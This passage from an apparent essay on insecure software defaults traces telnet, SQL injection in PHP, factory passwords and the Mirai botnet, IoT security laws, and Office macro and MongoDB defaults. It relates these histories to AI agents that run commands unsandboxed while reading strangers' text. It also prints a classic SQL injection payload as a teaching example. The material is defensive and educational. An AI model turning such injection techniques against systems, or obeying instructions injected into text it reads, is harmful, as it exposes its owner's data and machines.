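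Telnet's designers made at most a second-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, because they could hardly have foreseen a public internet in 1969. Keeping telnet on an ordinary server became a third-degree error soon after July 1995, when SSH, a better program, was available for free.

If the manufacturer of an old video recorder built in telnet and no longer issues updates, the owner may have to buy a new device to remove telnet. The owner may not know that telnet is there, and may never notice if an attacker uses the recorder against somebody else. Internet providers employ people who can turn telnet off or move to SSH, so their exposed routers look more like neglect than lock-in.

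Of the six choices in an agent loop, the choice of where code runs is the most like telnet. Running an agent's commands directly on its owner's computer is fairly safe while everything the agent reads comes from the owner, as telnet was among colleagues, but it becomes dangerous when the agent reads text from strangers. Where code runs can also be changed one machine at a time, as with the move from telnet to SSH.

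The comparison is too optimistic in one respect. People who switched to SSH could still do everything they had done with telnet, sometimes faster, but a sandbox removes access that an agent may need to finish its task.

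## SQL queries built by joining strings

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a program joins to its own SQL command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, whose structure they fix before any user input arrives. This takes almost no extra work, unlike setting up a sandbox, and some database software has supported it since the early 1990s. Yet MITRE, which runs the CVE list, still placed SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, though experts dispute how similar the two are.

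### How input becomes a command

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by name. A programmer can build the query by joining three pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

Here `name` is whatever the user typed.

| User types | Database receives |
|---|---|
| `Maria` | `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Maria'` |
| `x' OR '1'='1` | `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'` |

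The first query returns Maria's orders. In the second, the user's quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the input becomes an extra condition. Since '1' always equals '1', the database returns everyone's orders. A customer named O'Brien can also break the query by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name after the O and the remaining text isn't valid SQL.

The parameterised version has a placeholder where the name belongs:

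```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
execute(query, [name])
```

The database works out the query's structure from the first line alone, which has one condition comparing the customer column with one value. The name is sent separately and can only be used as that value. If a user types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that exact name and finds nobody. A search for O'Brien returns his orders because the database treats the apostrophe as part of his name.

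Programmers can also keep the joined query and clean the input first, usually by escaping it. This means doubling each quotation mark or putting a backslash before it, so that the database treats it as part of the text. But numbers in a query normally have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker can add a command there without typing a quotation mark. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warn that cleaning techniques are "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often possible to bypass. With a parameterised query, the database never interprets the value as SQL, so the program doesn't have to detect attacks in it.

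Parameters can supply values but not the names of tables or columns. If a page lets users choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed list.

### A safe method recommended for its speed

Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy (1998), gave one of the earliest public descriptions of the flaw in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. Microsoft's SQL Server let a program send several commands at once, so a visitor to a website could add a second command to the page's query. The visitor needed no database password, because the page had already logged in. In Forristal's sample code the page logs in as `sa`, the database's administrator account, which breaks the principle of least privilege and would have given the added command full control.

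One of Microsoft's page formats already doubled quotation marks automatically. Forristal got around this by entering `5551212 select * from table1` in a search by phone number. A colleague of his reported the problem to Microsoft, which, according to Forristal, replied that it was not a problem. Forristal advised developers to escape quotation marks and check that numbers contained only digits, but he thought it best to keep queries in the database and pass users' input as parameters.

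Database interfaces already offered parameters through prepared statements, queries that the database analyses in advance, usually with placeholders. Microsoft's *SQLPrepare Function* dates the command for preparing a statement to the first version of ODBC, a common interface between programs and databases. *The Life and Times of ODBC* (Griffin, 2012) puts ODBC's release in September 1992. *Java in a Nutshell Online Quick Reference for Java 1.1* records prepared statements in Java's standard library from version 1.1, which appeared in 1997.

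*PreparedStatement* (Sun Microsystems, 1999), a chapter in Sun's guide to Java databases, recommends prepared statements for queries that a program runs many times. It explains that they can run faster because the database has already analysed them, and it doesn't mention security.

Programmers who thought of prepared statements as a way to save time had a good reason to avoid them on websites, where a page may run each query only once. Microsoft's *Prepared Execution* advises against preparing a statement that will run only once, because running it directly is faster. A program can pass parameters without preparing the query first, but programmers could easily miss this. A columnist admits to having joined query strings and asks "who knew at the time?" in eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*.

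MySQL, the free database behind a large share of early websites, gained prepared statements only in June 2004, according to CISA and the FBI, so many website developers didn't have the safe method before then. Building a MySQL query from joined strings in 1998 was therefore closer to a second-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, though developers could already escape input. The same choice after 2004 was a third-degree error, because a better method was free and documented.

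### PHP's automatic escaping

Moving developers to the better method took a long time in PHP, a language for building websites. Its original MySQL functions, such as `mysql_query`, accepted a complete query as a single string. They had no way to pass parameters, so developers had to join any user input into the query string.

PHP partly made up for this with a feature called magic quotes, which automatically put a backslash before each quotation mark in text that users submitted. It began as a convenience for putting form data into queries, and PHP's documentation later described it as protection for beginners. PHP 3 and PHP 4 enabled it by default.

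Magic quotes did stop many simple attacks, including the one on the shop above, but they left several gaps:

- They did nothing for numbers.
- They did not cover text that a program had saved earlier and then took from the database to use in another query.
- They changed text that was never going near a database, so a web page might greet a customer as O\\'Brien.
- Some servers had them on and others off, so a program that relied on them could lose its protection when its owner changed hosts.

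PHP's core developers decided in November 2005 to remove magic quotes in PHP 6, a version they never released. *Magical Quotes in PHP* (Olson, 2008) set out a gradual plan that began with a warning in PHP 5.3. Olson worried most that 5.3 would suddenly switch off a feature that 5.2 still switched on by default, exposing websites that had depended on it without their owners' knowledge. He called for "an extremely strong education effort".

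The warning that magic quotes would be removed missed many of the people who needed it. *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé* (Convissor, 2011) points out that the configuration files that came with PHP turned magic quotes off, but PHP itself turned them on if nobody had set the option. The warning appeared only if someone had explicitly switched the feature on, so people who relied on PHP's built-in default used magic quotes without seeing it. PHP removed the feature in version 5.4, in 2012.

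### Eleven years to remove the old functions

PHP 5.0 introduced a safer interface, mysqli, in 2004, and the next version added another, PDO. Both support prepared statements. PHP's developers stopped adding features to the old functions and began to promote the new ones.

Many people kept using PHP's old MySQL functions, even for new projects, according to *On rumors of "PHP dropping MySQL"* (2014), a post by a member of Oracle's MySQL team. The functions were in many books and a great deal of existing software. The team knew that developers using them were missing out on prepared statements, but felt it couldn't simply remove something so widely used.

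| Year | What PHP's developers did |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Added mysqli, with prepared statements |
| 2012 | Discouraged the old functions in the manual, then voted 25 to 12 to add a warning to PHP itself |
| 2013 | Released PHP 5.5, which shows the warning when a program connects to MySQL |
| 2015 | Released PHP 7.0 without the old functions |

PHP's *ext/mysql deprecation* records the arguments made before the 2012 vote. Besides security, the reasons for the change were that the old code was hard to maintain and couldn't encrypt database connections. Opponents replied that WordPress, the popular blogging software, still required the old functions, and that hosting companies might not offer the new ones. Thousands of tutorials taught the old functions and would become useless or worse. One developer argued that the functions were not broken, since careful programmers had used them safely for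 years.

These objections describe increasing returns, since each new tutorial, plugin and hosting account made the old functions more useful to the next beginner. A programmer working alone could switch at any time, but WordPress could not switch without breaking plugins that called the old functions directly. It eventually supported both interfaces so that plugin developers could switch when they were ready, much as SSH servers had accepted both versions of their protocol.

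The vote to drop the old functions from PHP 7.0 passed by 28 to 12, according to PHP RFC Watch. *Remove deprecated functionality in PHP 7* (Popov, 2014) links to a separate package for people who still needed them. PHP removed the functions 11 years after mysqli's release and 17 years after Forristal's article.

Developers could still build queries by joining strings after PHP removed its original MySQL API, because mysqli also accepts a complete query as a single string. A reader posted a login example below *Original MySQL API*, the PHP manual page that announces the removal. The code uses mysqli but joins the username into the query. In a comment just above that line, the reader acknowledges that "Prepared Statements should be used here for security".

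### Flawed tutorials and copied code

If developers learn from examples, a flawed example could spread to many programs. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (Unruh, Shastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this by searching open-source PHP projects for code that resembled examples in flawed tutorials.

The researchers searched Google for six phrases, such as "mysql tutorial" and "php search form", and checked the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained a vulnerability, and in six of those it was SQL injection. The researchers then turned the vulnerable code into search patterns. People who copy code often rename things, so the patterns ignored variable names and the wording of text but kept the order of operations and the flow of data between them. A pattern might match any program that puts a value into a string and then passes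 that string to a function.

The search covered 64,415 GitHub projects and returned 820 matches. Unruh and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities, of which 80% were SQL injection.

| Stars from GitHub users | Projects | Matches | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 42,064 | 269 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 4 to 9 | 16,037 | 528 | 35 | 2.2 |
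| 10 or more | 6,314 | 23 | 2 | 0.3 |

Unruh and colleagues emphasise that matches in the least popular projects were the most likely to be vulnerable. Per project, however, the two less popular groups had similar vulnerability rates, and only the most popular group had a clearly lower one. The researchers noticed during their review that the better-known projects consistently used mysqli or PDO.

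The best evidence of copying is eight vulnerabilities that were exact copies of code from one tutorial on Google's first page of results. All eight were in projects with few stars. The other 109 only resemble tutorial code, and two programmers can easily write the same two lines independently, especially if PHP's functions encourage it. The tutorials may also have reflected how people already wrote PHP. The study therefore confirms that developers copy insecure examples but doesn't establish how much of the problem copying causes.

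The search found 117 cases of SQL injection in 64,415 projects, but the problem may have been more common than that. The search could find only code with nearly the same structure as a few examples, and one extra line in the middle was enough to prevent a match. It also left out projects of 3 megabytes or more.

### How common SQL injection is now

SQL injection is probably less common on websites than it was in the 2000s, according to *Awareness for Web Security*, an article from the German technology publisher heise about the Top Ten list of web risks compiled by OWASP, a non-profit. OWASP ranked injection first in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. The category also covers other kinds of injection, and in 2021 OWASP added cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view. Injection fell in the ranking despite this addition, but the list doesn't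 show how much SQL injection contributed to the fall.

MITRE's list counts SQL injection separately. It placed the flaw third in 2024 and second in 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the latest ranking uses 39,080 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025. The score for each type of weakness is

score = frequency × severity × 100

with frequency and average severity both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. SQL injection can therefore climb the list while its number of cases falls, if other weaknesses fall faster. MITRE also changed its method in 2025. It had previously converted every record to a simplified set of 130 categories, and now it uses the more specific category that each record gives. A rise of one place is too small to interpret across such a change.

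The CVE list behind this ranking mostly covers software distributed to others, so a flaw in a website that a company writes for its own use will rarely appear on it. Counts also rise when more researchers look for vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, linked 29,695 records to SQL injection by October 2026, but this total covers all years and can only grow.

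Attackers seem to exploit relatively few of the reported cases of SQL injection. MITRE found that four of the SQL injection vulnerabilities in its sample also appear in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for a similar flaw in which input becomes an operating-system command.

### The MOVEit attacks

A single exploited flaw can still affect millions of people. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer product. According to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people.

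Probably few of those people chose MOVEit or knew that an organisation was using it for their data. This fits Anderson and Moore's argument about incentives, since Progress saved no money by protecting people who were not its customers.

On 25 March 2024, CISA (2024) announced a joint alert with the FBI asking software makers to eliminate SQL injection. Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) identifies the MOVEit attacks as the reason, though the alert doesn't name MOVEit. CISA and the FBI noted that security specialists had been calling the flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007. They urged senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code and told customers to ask whether vendors had done one.

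The alert blames the flaw on developers' inattention, but its technical advice doesn't depend on making them more attentive. It recommends libraries "that make the secure route the default one for developers" and automatic checks on every proposed code change.

### Why safer libraries work better than advice

For years, the main response to SQL injection was to tell developers to be careful. In a large program, even very careful developers are likely to make a mistake in at least one query, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program contains 500 queries that include user input, and its developers handle each one correctly 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one vulnerable query is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If they handle each one correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance is still 39%.

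The mistake is also hard to notice, as are the forgotten prohibitions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. A query built by joining strings works in a test with a customer called Maria because the name has no apostrophe to end the SQL string early.

Object-relational mappers reduce the number of chances to make the mistake. These libraries let programmers work with database records as ordinary objects in their own language, and write the SQL for them. In Django, a framework for building websites in Python that appeared in 2005, the shop's query could be:

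```
Order.objects.filter(customer=name)
```

Django and similar libraries build queries with placeholders and pass values as parameters, so a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection is still protected from it. The safe code is also shorter than code that joins strings, and people adopted these libraries largely because they saved work. Most of them also accept handwritten SQL for unusual queries, and a programmer who joins strings there reintroduces the flaw.

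Google closed most of that gap with interfaces that reject joined queries. In the version it has published for the programming language Go, the function that creates a query accepts only text that a programmer wrote directly in the source code:

```
safesql.New("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?")              accepted
safesql.New("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'") rejected
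```

The value of `name` doesn't exist until the program runs, so the second line is not fixed text. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, shows the developer an error within seconds. Programmers can still build complicated queries by joining pieces of fixed text. Someone who needs an exception has to call a separate function, which reviewers can search for. If five of the 500 queries need exceptions, reviewers have five to examine closely. At the same 99% reliability, the chance that at least one query is vulnerable falls from over 99% to about 5%.

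It is uncertain how much of the decline in SQL injection these libraries caused, because nobody ran a controlled comparison and other defences improved over the same period. Unruh and colleagues observed that well-known projects used the newer interfaces, which fits the explanation, but such projects also tend to have more experienced developers and more reviewers.

A developer who gets Google's error can add a placeholder and safely get exactly the same result. Developers who get the error tied to LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` flag have no such substitute, and setting the flag takes much less work than building a sandbox.

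## Factory passwords on connected devices

A person who buys an internet-connected camera can't redesign it and may not know it has a password, whereas a programmer who has built a SQL query by joining strings can change the code. For years, many makers of routers, cameras and video recorders gave every unit of a model the same username and password. In 2016, a program called Mirai used a short list of these logins to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. California, the UK and the EU have since passed laws on how such products must be set up when sold. The EU's law also covers software, probably including some agents.

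### Why makers chose one password and buyers kept it

With a shared password, a factory can copy identical software onto every camera. The maker can print the password in the manual, support staff can read it out to any caller, and someone installing forty cameras doesn't have to look up a separate password for each one. If each camera has its own password, the maker has to generate it, store it on the right unit, print it on a matching label and help owners who lose the label.

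*The threat of convenient connectivity*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes makers rushing to add internet connections to household goods, often treating security as an afterthought. Some published their universal passwords on their own websites for convenience.

Buyers had little reason to change the password, because the camera worked just as well with the factory one. Even an infected device could seem normal. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) estimated that most infected devices searched for new victims at less than 250 bytes per second, which is easy to miss on a home connection. Mirai's operators then used the devices to attack other people, so, as in Anderson and Moore's argument, those who could have prevented the harm mostly didn't suffer it.

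Shukla, a researcher who had tried to warn manufacturers about insecure devices, told Threatpost that the companies "don't care about security". This was one frustrated person's view, but it is consistent with the manufacturers' incentives.

Makers had an alternative to shared default passwords. By 2010, one Polycom video-conferencing model used each unit's serial number as its default password. Serial numbers can be predictable, but one published password would not open every unit. Sharing a password also had no strong increasing returns, since a camera with its own password works with the same networks and apps. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the shared password was a third-degree error, and a maker could correct it in its next model without waiting for anyone else.

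### A scan of the internet in 2010

Cui and Stolfo, two researchers at Columbia University, made the first global measurement in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*. Their scanner searched 3.2 billion internet addresses for devices that offered a login by telnet or through a web page. It identified each device's model from its response, tried only the published factory login for that model, recorded the result and disconnected.

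The scanner found 3.9 million devices of the types it could test. Of these, 540,435 (13.8%) gave full control to anyone with the factory password.

| Type of device | Devices found | Share that accepted the factory password |
|---|---|---|
| Video conferencing | 43,349 | 55% |
| Office appliances, such as printers | 132,991 | 41% |
| Cameras | 5,080 | 40% |
| Equipment issued by internet and TV providers | 1,362,347 | 27% |
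| Home networking | 445,147 | 8% |
| Company networking | 1,689,245 | 2% |

Company networking equipment probably has a low rate because professional administrators manage it. Printers and video-conferencing units are often in the same buildings, but perhaps no one is responsible for their passwords. Equipment that providers issued to customers had a much higher rate than home networking equipment, although the providers managed it centrally and could have changed the passwords.

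More than 300,000 of the vulnerable devices belonged to two internet providers in Asia. Without those devices, the overall rate would fall below 7%. The 13.8% figure is therefore a poor measure of how a typical owner behaves, and the two providers could have fixed much of the problem.

The rate applies only to products with a well-known factory login, not to connected devices in general, because Cui and Stolfo excluded models such as the Polycom unit. Their count of vulnerable devices is a minimum, since the scanner couldn't reach devices behind a home router. Their later paper, *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability*, reported more than 1.1 million vulnerable devices.

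They also retested 102,896 vulnerable devices after about four months. Only 54,429 were still reachable, and 96.75% of those still accepted the factory password. The other 48,467 might have been switched off, moved to a new address or secured. Even if their owners had secured all of them, 51% of the 102,896 devices would still have been vulnerable.

Few network operators seem to have noticed the scan. The researchers had published an explanation of the project and a way to opt out, and they corresponded with 36 operators. None of the 36 worked for an internet provider, and none was in Asia, where the scanner had found most of the vulnerable devices.

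### Mirai

Mirai, a botnet or group of infected machines controlled by an outside operator, began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each infected device searched the internet for others that accepted telnet connections and tried to log in with entries from a list of 62 username and password pairs. Many of the pairs were the factory logins for particular cameras, recorders and routers.

Antonakakis and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months. They mainly monitored a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses, where nearly all incoming traffic comes from scanners or faulty machines. Mirai's search messages had a distinctive numerical pattern, so the researchers could count the devices searching at the start of each hour. They also collected copies of the program and obtained records from the companies it attacked.

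| Date | Estimated infected devices |
|---|---|
| First 10 minutes, 1 August 2016 | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

Factory passwords were enough for the first 200,000 to 300,000 infections. Infections peaked at 600,000 after someone added an attack on a software flaw in certain home routers. Popular accounts therefore overstate the effect of factory passwords by attributing all 600,000 infections to them.

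The operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network with traffic so that users can't reach it. On 21 September 2016, they attacked the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average attack on his site. A month later, they attacked Dyn, which helped browsers find the addresses of many large websites. This disrupted access to sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

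The real target of the Dyn attack may have been gaming services. The operators also attacked PlayStation and Xbox systems that day, and the Dyn addresses they chose served PlayStation. About 71% of the attacking machines sampled matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may have taken part.

The researchers counted 15,194 attacks in five months. Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, was attacked most often, 616 times. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 41% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. An American website owner had no practical way to make a camera owner in Colombia change a password.

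A unique random password on each device would have stopped this way of spreading. Eight random lowercase letters and digits allow 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible passwords, so a list of 62 guesses would open about one device in 45 billion.

### Three laws about how products are sold

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), which requires makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, giving each unit a different preset password counts as reasonable, and so does requiring the user to create a new login before first using the device. Under the second option, a maker can still put identical software on every unit. A later amendment, recorded in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets makers comply through an approved security label instead.

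The UK's rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists three requirements: makers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, must publish a way to report security problems, and must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Passwords also can't follow a simple count, such as `camera001`, `camera002`.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers hardware and software. It requires makers to assess a product's security risks and, where applicable, to sell it with a "secure by default configuration". A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a product made specially for that customer.

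| | California | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules on defaults apply | From 1 January 2020 | From 29 April 2024 | From 11 December 2027 |
| Who enforces them | The state's attorney general and local government lawyers | The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum penalty | None stated in the law | £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

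Buyers can't sue a maker under California's law. The law also names no specific penalties, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit pointed out in *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law*. Makers therefore face a much clearer financial threat in the UK and the EU.

### Thin evidence of what the laws changed

The best figures on passwords come from before the UK rules took effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for DSIT, the government department responsible for the policy, surveyed manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 33 that took part, 17 already met the password rule for all their products. Excluding the six that considered the rule irrelevant to them, 63% met it.

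These 33 were fewer than a tenth of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified. Some others had refused because they feared admitting that they didn't comply, so the real compliance rate may have been lower. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 32 met the password rule at least partly.

Manufacturers told the researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, except for the one about update periods. They complained mostly about paperwork, deadlines and uncertainty about which products the law covered. If giving each device a secure password was straightforward, technical difficulty does little to explain why so many manufacturers had not done it earlier.

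In the first days of the UK rules, the testing company SafeShark checked 124 products and found that 92 (74%) failed. The details in Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) concern information missing from websites, which could make even a device with an excellent password fail. Only 41% of the manufacturers' sites explained how to report a flaw, and a quarter of the product sites gave the required support date.

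Vulnerability reporting policies are easier to study than default passwords because anyone can look for a policy on a company's website, while checking a password usually means buying the device. *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure* (Rowe) cites a worldwide survey, from after the UK rules took effect, in which 35.59% of manufacturers had such a policy. The survey's next edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), found that over half of manufacturers still offered no way to report a flaw, according to IoT Insider. The surveys provide no evidence about passwords, and only weak evidence about British compliance because many of these companies may not sell in the UK.

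The regulator has taken a gentle approach to enforcement. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes more than 100 product assessments in the year to March 2026, including test purchases of smart locks, plugs and thermostats. OPSS also checked the reporting policies of more than 200 manufacturers. It described its work as supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement". Its account of this work gives no failure rate.

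OPSS's two half-yearly lists of published enforcement actions from April 2025 to March 2026 include notices about glass, plywood and toys, but none under the connected-product rules. Makers may have corrected faults after informal advice, which wouldn't appear in these lists. Still, a company deciding whether to comply had seen no public penalty that year.

Attackers were still guessing passwords three years after California's law took effect. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*, nearly 98% of password-guessing attempts on decoy devices that the security company Kaspersky ran in the first half of 2023 used telnet. In a test by the consumer group Which?, cited in ICAEW's *New laws to bolster smart device security*, five devices received 2,684 attempts to guess weak default passwords in a week, or about 77 per device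 per day. These figures show that attackers still found guessing worthwhile, but not how many devices had guessable passwords.

A stronger test would repeat Cui and Stolfo's scan before and after a law took effect and compare devices made in different years. Without such a test, the laws' effect on factory passwords remains largely unmeasured.

### Devices that were already sold

Even with perfect compliance, the number of devices with shared factory passwords would fall slowly. Suppose people own a million cameras with such passwords and replace 100,000 of them each year, oldest first. If every new camera complies with the law, half a million of the old ones remain after five years. Mirai's record attack on Krebs's site used fewer than 300,000 devices.

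In 2010, Cui and Stolfo argued that even if every manufacturer stopped using well-known passwords, somebody would still have to secure the devices already in use. They recommended starting with internet providers, which controlled many devices at once. Mirai's later decline suggests that providers can help. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, and Antonakakis and colleagues thought that some operators had probably taken action.

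The UK rules apply to all products still on sale, including those made before the rules took effect. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap stock already in warehouses and shops. But the rules don't cover a camera someone has already installed, and its maker may have closed or stopped issuing updates.

A password rule leaves other weaknesses in place. Antonakakis and colleagues called random default passwords a first step and expected attackers to turn to software flaws, as Mirai's operators had already done with routers. They recommended that devices install updates automatically and refuse connections from the wider internet unless somebody allows them. After the router attacks of November 2016, Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers quickly because it had an automatic update system.

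### Whether the EU law reaches agent software

The California and UK laws do little about agents that people install on their computers. The California law covers physical devices and does not make manufacturers responsible for unrelated software that users add. The UK law covers connectable products and their associated software but exempts most laptops and desktop computers.

The Cyber Resilience Act is broader. It applies to software supplied commercially in the EU if people can be expected to connect it to a device or network. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI seem to qualify, since companies supply them for use on customers' computers and they connect to a model over the internet. The Act can also cover a maker's online service if the product needs that service to work. An agent that runs entirely on a company's website is more likely to fall outside the Act.

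Open-source agents and frameworks fall into several groups:

- A person who publishes an agent for free and doesn't make money from it has no duties under the Act, and neither do people who merely contribute code.
- A company that uses free software to make money may have the full duties of a manufacturer. LangChain gives away its libraries and sells services for developers who use them, so its position depends on how closely the two are connected.
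- A foundation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use can count as a "steward". It needs a security policy and has to cooperate with authorities, but it can't be fined. The Agentic AI Foundation might have this role for MCP's official software kits.
- A company that builds a commercial agent from open-source parts is responsible for the finished product and has to take care in choosing those parts.

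The last rule matters most for frameworks. If a company sells an agent built with a free library that runs commands without a sandbox, the company can't blame the library's defaults for an insecure product. This puts the duty on the company, which knows what the agent's tools do.

The Act doesn't define a secure default for an agent. A regulator could reasonably ask why an agent that reads text from strangers can run commands with its owner's full access. The maker might answer that a classifier reviews those commands, or that a sandbox would prevent ordinary work. The maker would at least have to put its reasons in writing in the required risk assessment, which is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked of designers who depart from their principles.

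As of early December 2026, makers do not yet have to supply secure defaults. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including those in older products. The rules on product design, which cover defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the EU market before then are exempt from the design rules unless their makers modify them substantially. An old camera could stay exempt for the rest of its life, but few agents are likely to stay exempt for long because they change so often.

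## What made vendors change insecure defaults

Microsoft, MongoDB and Elastic all changed insecure defaults before the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act. Each had known about the danger for years. Millions of website owners had to adopt encryption separately, and browser makers, a free certificate service and the US government pushed them to do so.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document, for example one that fills in a monthly report. It can also copy itself into other documents or install malicious software. According to CERT/CC (1999), macro viruses for Microsoft Word appeared as early as 1995, and more than 1,000 variants existed for Word and other products by 1998. The Melissa macro virus began spreading by email on Friday 26 March 1999 and had reached more than 100,000 computers by Monday. CERT/CC's advice was to "disable macros by default".

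Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) credits Microsoft's security improvements of the early 2000s with making macro viruses rare for a time. They returned when attackers began persuading users to turn macros on. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the Office threats the company detected at business customers used macros. Microsoft let administrators block macros in files from the internet, but left the block optional.

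Office already had macros off by default, as Check Point Research's *The Death of Please Enable Macros and What It Means* points out, but users could turn them on by clicking a single button. An attacker only had to write a document that gave the reader a reason to click. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet. Users who want to run such a macro now have to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

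Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the block works. Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to downloads and email attachments. When someone opens a labelled file, Office blocks its macros unless an exception applies, such as a folder the user has marked as trusted, a signature from a trusted publisher or a company policy. Macros also run if the user had enabled them in the same file before the default changed.

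Blocking macros stopped some legitimate work. Office could block them in files that staff opened from a shared company drive, downloaded from SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing service) or used as templates. Microsoft advised companies to find out which macros their departments relied on and to ask suppliers to sign them.

The change began reaching preview users on 12 April 2022, but Microsoft temporarily reversed it in July. Malwarebytes quotes a user who couldn't get the new warning to appear. A Microsoft employee replied that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologised that it had begun before any announcement. Microsoft said on 20 July that it would resume the rollout, which restarted a week later. The company said it had rewritten its instructions for shared drives and SharePoint, and mentioned no change to the block itself. Customers on the slowest update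 schedule received the block in January 2023.

Attackers started to abandon macros before most users had the block. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft had announced a similar restriction on an older type of Excel macro at the start of that period. For the newer type, Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts as just under 70 campaigns in October and about 21 in June, which are small enough that one large criminal group could change them noticeably. IBM provides stronger evidence from after the rollout, reporting that spam carrying documents with malicious macros fell by 93% in 2023.

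Many attackers switched to Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images, and Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns that used them. Windows put the Mark of the Web on a downloaded disk image but not on the document inside it, so Office didn't recognise the document as coming from the internet. According to Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way*, attackers were still experimenting a year later and hadn't found one reliable replacement. The block therefore took away their most dependable method, but none of these figures measures how many computers they infected.

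### MongoDB and Elasticsearch

The MongoDB database became popular partly because it was quick to install. Early versions accepted connections from any address and required no password, so anyone who found a server on the internet could read or delete its data. Security Affairs' *MongoDB admins exposed 600 terabytes of data by using un-patched versions* quotes the programmer Roman Shtylman, who argued in 2012 that the default should "lockdown as much as possible" and expose the database only if the user asked.

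MongoDB's developers took a little over two years to act on this. From version 2.6, the official packages for the main Linux families accepted connections only from programs on the same machine by default. The company extended this default to all its downloads with version 3.6 in late 2017, according to MongoDB's release notes.

The number of open servers rose after the first change. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* counted nearly 30,000 in 2015, and its follow-up, *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, found at least 35,000 later that year. The most common version among them was 3.0.7, which had the safer default. Shodan suggested that people were overriding that default, or upgrading the program while keeping their old configuration files.

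On New Year's Day 2017, attackers began wiping open databases and leaving ransom notes in their place. The number of hijacked databases grew from 200 to 27,000 in nine days, according to SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017). The researcher Victor Gevers noticed a suspicious number of databases with names such as "readme" and "readplease" (Krebs on Security, 2017).

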